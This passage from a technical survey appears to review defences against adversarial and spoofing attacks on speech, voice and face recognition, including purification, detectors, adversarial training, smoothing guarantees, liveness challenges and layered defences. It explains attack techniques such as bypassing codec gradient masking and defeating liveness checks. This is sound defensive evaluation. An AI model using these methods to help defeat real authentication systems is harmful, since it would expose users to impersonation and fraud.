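Bai and colleagues also tested more elaborate ways of cleaning a recording. AudioPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy sound back into natural sound. The researchers' own method, PnP, uses a network to choose noise that suits each recording. The figures in the table are equal error rates.

| Defence | Ordinary recordings | Plain attack | Adaptive attack |
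|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| PnP, noise simply added | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| PnP, noise blended in | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| PnP, noise blended in twice | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

The best defences kept much of their effectiveness against attackers who adapted, but they also caused more errors for genuine users. AudioPure more than doubled the error rate on ordinary recordings.

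Bai and colleagues argue that AudioPure's protection comes mostly from the noise it adds, because leaving out the step that removes the noise barely changed the result under a non-adaptive attack (4.05% against 3.85%). Under an adaptive attack, however, random noise of about the same strength did four times worse than AudioPure. Removing the noise may really make an attack harder, or it may only make the gradient harder to compute, in which case a better attack would get past AudioPure as well.

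Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, found a clear case of a hidden gradient. A neural codec compresses sound by replacing each piece with the nearest entry in a learned table. After a tiny change to the sound, the codec usually picks the same entry, so the gradient through this step is zero and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the sound.

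They put three such codecs in front of a small version of Whisper. A plain attack on the unprotected model raised its word error rate from 5.25% to 76.78%. A common adaptive attack gets around the zero gradient by treating the codec as if it left the sound unchanged. At the same strength, it raised the error rate to only about 7% with any of the three codecs. This should have raised suspicion, because a plain attack with a fifth of the amplitude had reached 9% to 11%. An attacker who knows about a defence can ignore it and use the plain attack, so an adaptive attack should do at least as much damage if it is any good.

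The researchers then built a better one. While computing the attack, they replaced the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries, in which the weight of entry eⱼ is proportional to

exp( −‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ )

Here r is the piece of encoded sound. When τ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest entry, but a small change in r still shifts the average slightly, which restores the gradient. When tested on the real codecs, this attack caused substantially more errors at the strong and medium compression settings and largely removed the advantage of the medium settings.

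EnCodec, one of the three codecs, had stopped almost every attack in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), which tested language models that accept sound. Those attacks were not designed to get past it. The paper warns that an informed attacker could adapt, and shows that recordings optimised over many time shifts still worked against a simpler defence that shifts the recording in time.

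### Detecting adversarial audio

A detector tries to reject adversarial recordings without altering the audio. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022) describes one that reached nearly 100% accuracy on spoken commands, but only against the one attack its developers had trained it on. Detectors of this type need a new classifier for every threat.

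Other detectors clean the recording and check whether the recognition system's output changes, since cleaning tends to destroy a finely tuned perturbation. When Bai and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 1% of genuine recordings, most of their cleaning methods detected 93% to 97% of attacks. These attacks were also not designed to evade the detector, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for a recording that scores well both before and after cleaning.

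*WaveGuard* (2021), an earlier detector that relies on transforming the recording, was at least tested on adaptive attacks with thresholds chosen beforehand. This is the right procedure, because a company can't adjust its threshold to an attack it hasn't seen.

Another defence runs several speech recognition systems and raises an alarm when their transcripts differ. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports 99.88% accuracy for this method. It depends on attacks failing to transfer from one system to another, which may change, according to the paper. Liao and colleagues have since made recordings that mislead several models at once, but the detector might still catch them because the models may produce different wrong transcripts. To escape detection, an attacker must make every model produce the same wrong transcript, which is much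 harder.

### Training on attacks

Instead of filtering inputs, developers can change the model. Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the expected maximum loss:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The developers alternate between computing adversarial examples against the current model and adjusting the model to recognize those examples correctly. The attack is adaptive from the start because it always targets the latest version of the model.

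Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) reports that it distorts the embedding space in face verification. The adversarially trained entry in the 2025 face recognition competition struggled even with clean images, though its developers may just have trained it badly.

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) has better measurements, from models that recognise places but, like face recognition models, compare embeddings. After three passes through the training data, ordinary adversarial training had lowered two models' accuracy on clean images by 9.5 and 6.9 percentage points. A gentler variant kept the loss below 5 points, and the models then found the right place in 47.3% and 55.3% of searches under attack, compared with none for the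 original models. The figures for faces may differ. But even the smaller loss would be unacceptable at a border gate, where the best algorithms wrongly reject one or two travellers in a thousand.

The protection also depends on the set S of changes used in training. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues retrained five face recognition networks on images with computed rectangles pasted over part of the face. Before retraining, patterned glasses and stickers fooled one network, VGGFace, 98% to 99% of the time. After retraining, it resisted more than 70% of them. Patterned face masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five networks. On the fifth, FaceNet, retraining cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but helped much less against glasses and stickers. The tests used image files, and each network could recognise only 100 people.

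*Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) trains a recogniser of spoken letters in this way and relies on the common assumption that a model which withstands the standard gradient attack will also withstand other gradient attacks. Tong and colleagues' masks show that this assumption can fail badly when the attacker is allowed to alter a different part of the input.

Speech developers can use fewer resources by training on recordings with ordinary noise. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that this training made attacks by attackers with full knowledge of the model slightly less successful or more audible. It also found no clear connection between a model's word error rate on ordinary speech and its resistance to attack, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

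### Guarantees and their size

A mathematical guarantee would end the contest between defence and attack, at least for the changes it covers. The usual method is randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the answer that most copies receive. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a copy receives the winning answer with probability of at least p, then no change shorter than

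R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This is the simplified form of the bound in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020). If p is below one half, the system gives no answer.

For a face crop with 37,632 values between 0 and 1, very heavy noise with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 gives an R of 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. If the change is spread evenly over the whole picture, each value can change by about three-quarters of one brightness level out of 255. Patterned glasses that cover 8% of the picture and typically change each value there by 0.5 produce a change with a length of about 27, or 47 times R. Showing with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes 299 noisy copies that all agree, so the network has to run about 300 times for each decision.

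More noise gives a larger guarantee but lower accuracy, as *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes for voices. The model must also handle the noise, and the one in the study had further training for this purpose.

Buyers of audio systems have to ask what a guarantee covers. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that adding noise to the waveform gives a guarantee about waveforms, while adding it to the computed features gives one about features. A guarantee about features can look better yet offer little assurance about the sound an attacker plays. *TransferBreaker* (2026) presents a speech recognition defence against transferred attacks, but offers no guarantee. It observes that a strong enough guarantee of the correct transcript would also rule out hidden commands, because the system could not then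 output the attacker's text.

### Depth, heat and infrared

Other defences change what the attacker has to fake. A depth camera stops flat props such as photos and screens, but can still be fooled by masks, which have the right shape. In *UiAs* (2026), Chen, Lyu and colleagues had people wear realistic masks of enrolled users, costing about $2,000 each, and try to unlock phones and tablets from four manufacturers. Flat attacks failed on every device, but the masks succeeded in 37% to 83% of attempts. The researchers withheld the device names, so the rates can't be attributed to depth cameras in particular. Masks also weaken thermal sensing, because they absorb the wearer's body heat.

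Infrared light alone gives no depth information, and computer-designed glasses have fooled research models that use infrared. Depth data can also be forged. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) cites earlier demonstrations of attacks that injected depth maps generated by a neural network. The main drawback is the need for sensors that only a limited share of phones have, according to *Time-Aware Face Anti-Spoofing with Rotation Invariant Local Binary Patterns and Deep Learning* (2024).

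### Random light and random gestures

A system can also demand a response that nobody could have recorded in advance. *Face Flashing* (2018) describes a check that lights up the user's face with the phone's screen and examines the reflection through the camera. If an attacker holds up a screen at the same distance instead of a face, it gives a strong glare. *Deep Learning meets Liveness Detection* (2021) explains that timing also helps, because a real face reflects the light at once while a forged response arrives late.

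The cornea, the clear front of the eye, acts as a small mirror. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) displayed a pattern on the screen during video calls and found almost no trace of it in the eyes of deepfakes. The deepfake programs did not try to draw the reflection, so the test did not cover attackers who adapt. In Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), the biometrics researcher Stephanie Schuckers describes a version that shows random shapes in random order. A deepfake would have to draw each shape in the eye as it appears, which she says "really raises the bar".

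How hard such a check is to beat depends on how quickly the deepfake responds. Kably (2026), in *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification*, simulated a related check, in which the eyes follow a moving dot and the pupils react to its brightness. The probability that a genuine session looked more genuine than a deepfake was 0.95 when the deepfake needed an extra 50 milliseconds to respond, 0.72 at 25 milliseconds, and 0.50, no better than chance, with no delay. Ten rounds of the check raised the 0.72 to 0.97 but left the 0.50 unchanged. The check also accepts a live accomplice whose real eyes follow the dot, and a reflection check would probably accept someone in a mask with eye holes.

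These figures come from a model of human reactions. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested real people, using random gestures instead of light. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, 72 of them with a live face swap. The system accepted 2 of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 26%. The researchers also left out sessions that ran out of time, so genuine users who respond slowly may fail even more often.

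The detector did worse against one of the two face-swap programs when the person covered part of their face with a hand than when they sat still. This gesture usually disturbs a face swap, but that program had a setting that keeps objects in front of the face intact. The study had no comparison with the setting off, though the result is what one would expect from an attacker who has prepared for the challenge.

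### Proof of the camera

As deepfakes improve, some vendors have stopped relying on the picture alone. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a threat to age assurance* (2026) reports that the vendor Yoti argues for checking an image's source as well as its content. For example, a phone can sign each image with a secret key in its hardware, so that the server can reject images from anywhere else.

Signing images stops many injection attacks but not presentation attacks, because a genuine camera will also sign a picture of a mask or a screen. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, told the FIDO conference that attackers inject images into the camera feed, inside the app or device, or between the app and the server. A signature added in the app doesn't show that an image is genuine if the attacker had already replaced the camera feed. Allgrove also said that vendors disagree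 about which of these points they are responsible for, so a bank could buy two products and still have a gap between them.

### Limits, hidden scores and second factors

Some attacks need to query the target many times. FAKEBOB, which uses the scores that a voice matcher returns, succeeded 76.60% of the time against Bai and colleagues' unprotected model. A service that returns only "yes" or "no" and locks after a few failures withholds most of the information such an attack needs.

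Attackers without access to the target model can still use transfer attacks, though their success varies widely. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* reports an evasion attack that, with full access to the model, worked on 99.8% of photographs from each of two collections. When transferred to another model, the attack worked on 87.6% of one collection and 5.3% of the other. An attacker can also practise on the same commercial service by buying an account, as in the master-face attacks.

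A limit on attempts has to leave genuine users a few tries. At Firc and colleagues' rates, three independent tries would cut the share of genuine users locked out from 11.1% to about 0.1%, but raise an attacker's chance of success from 2.8% to about 8%. If the same people fail every time, for instance because of a poor camera, the extra tries help the attacker without helping those users.

A second factor, such as approval in an app on the customer's registered phone, means that even a perfect copy of the face or voice isn't enough. It doesn't stop a caller who talks the customer into approving a payment, or a thief who has the phone and can unlock it. It also gives little protection when an impostor opens a new account, because they register their own phone.

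### How far layers multiply

Suppose two layers each pass 10% of attacks. The share that passes both is

P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given that the attack passed the first)

If two layers each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of attacks pass both. If the second layer fails on exactly the same attacks as the first, the rate stays at 10% and the second layer adds nothing. The rate can also fall in between. Suppose a fifth of attacks use a tool that gets past each layer half the time, independently, and the rest always fail. Each layer still lets through 10% of attacks, but 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, pass both, which is five times the rate expected if all failures were independent.

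Defence layers that do similar work tend to fail against the same attacks. Bai and colleagues combined AudioPure with the version of PnP that blends noise in once. Under adaptive attack, the combination had an equal error rate of 11.95%, slightly worse than either defence alone (10.40% and 11.15%).

Different sensors can fail for the same reason. Chen and colleagues used radio waves and sound to distinguish skin from mask material. With both sensors, accuracy was 97.92% on people in the training data and 58.40% on new people, where guessing gives about 50%. Radio waves alone did better on new people, at 62.23%. Both sensors went wrong because the shape of the face affected both signals. A redesigned system that subtracts what the two signals share reached 93.25% on new people.

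Firc and colleagues' results are more hopeful. When volunteers covered their faces with a hand, the prepared face swap scored better on the detector but also took longer to respond, so measuring response time could catch some swaps that the image check missed. An attacker with a faster computer might remove that signal too.

A face check and a key stored in a phone are more likely to fail independently than two checks on the same image or recording, because a better deepfake does not reveal the key. When both checks use the same image or recording, a buyer should not multiply the vendors' separate figures to estimate their combined performance. The laboratory has to run the same attacks through the complete system, including attacks computed against both layers at once, and count how many succeed.
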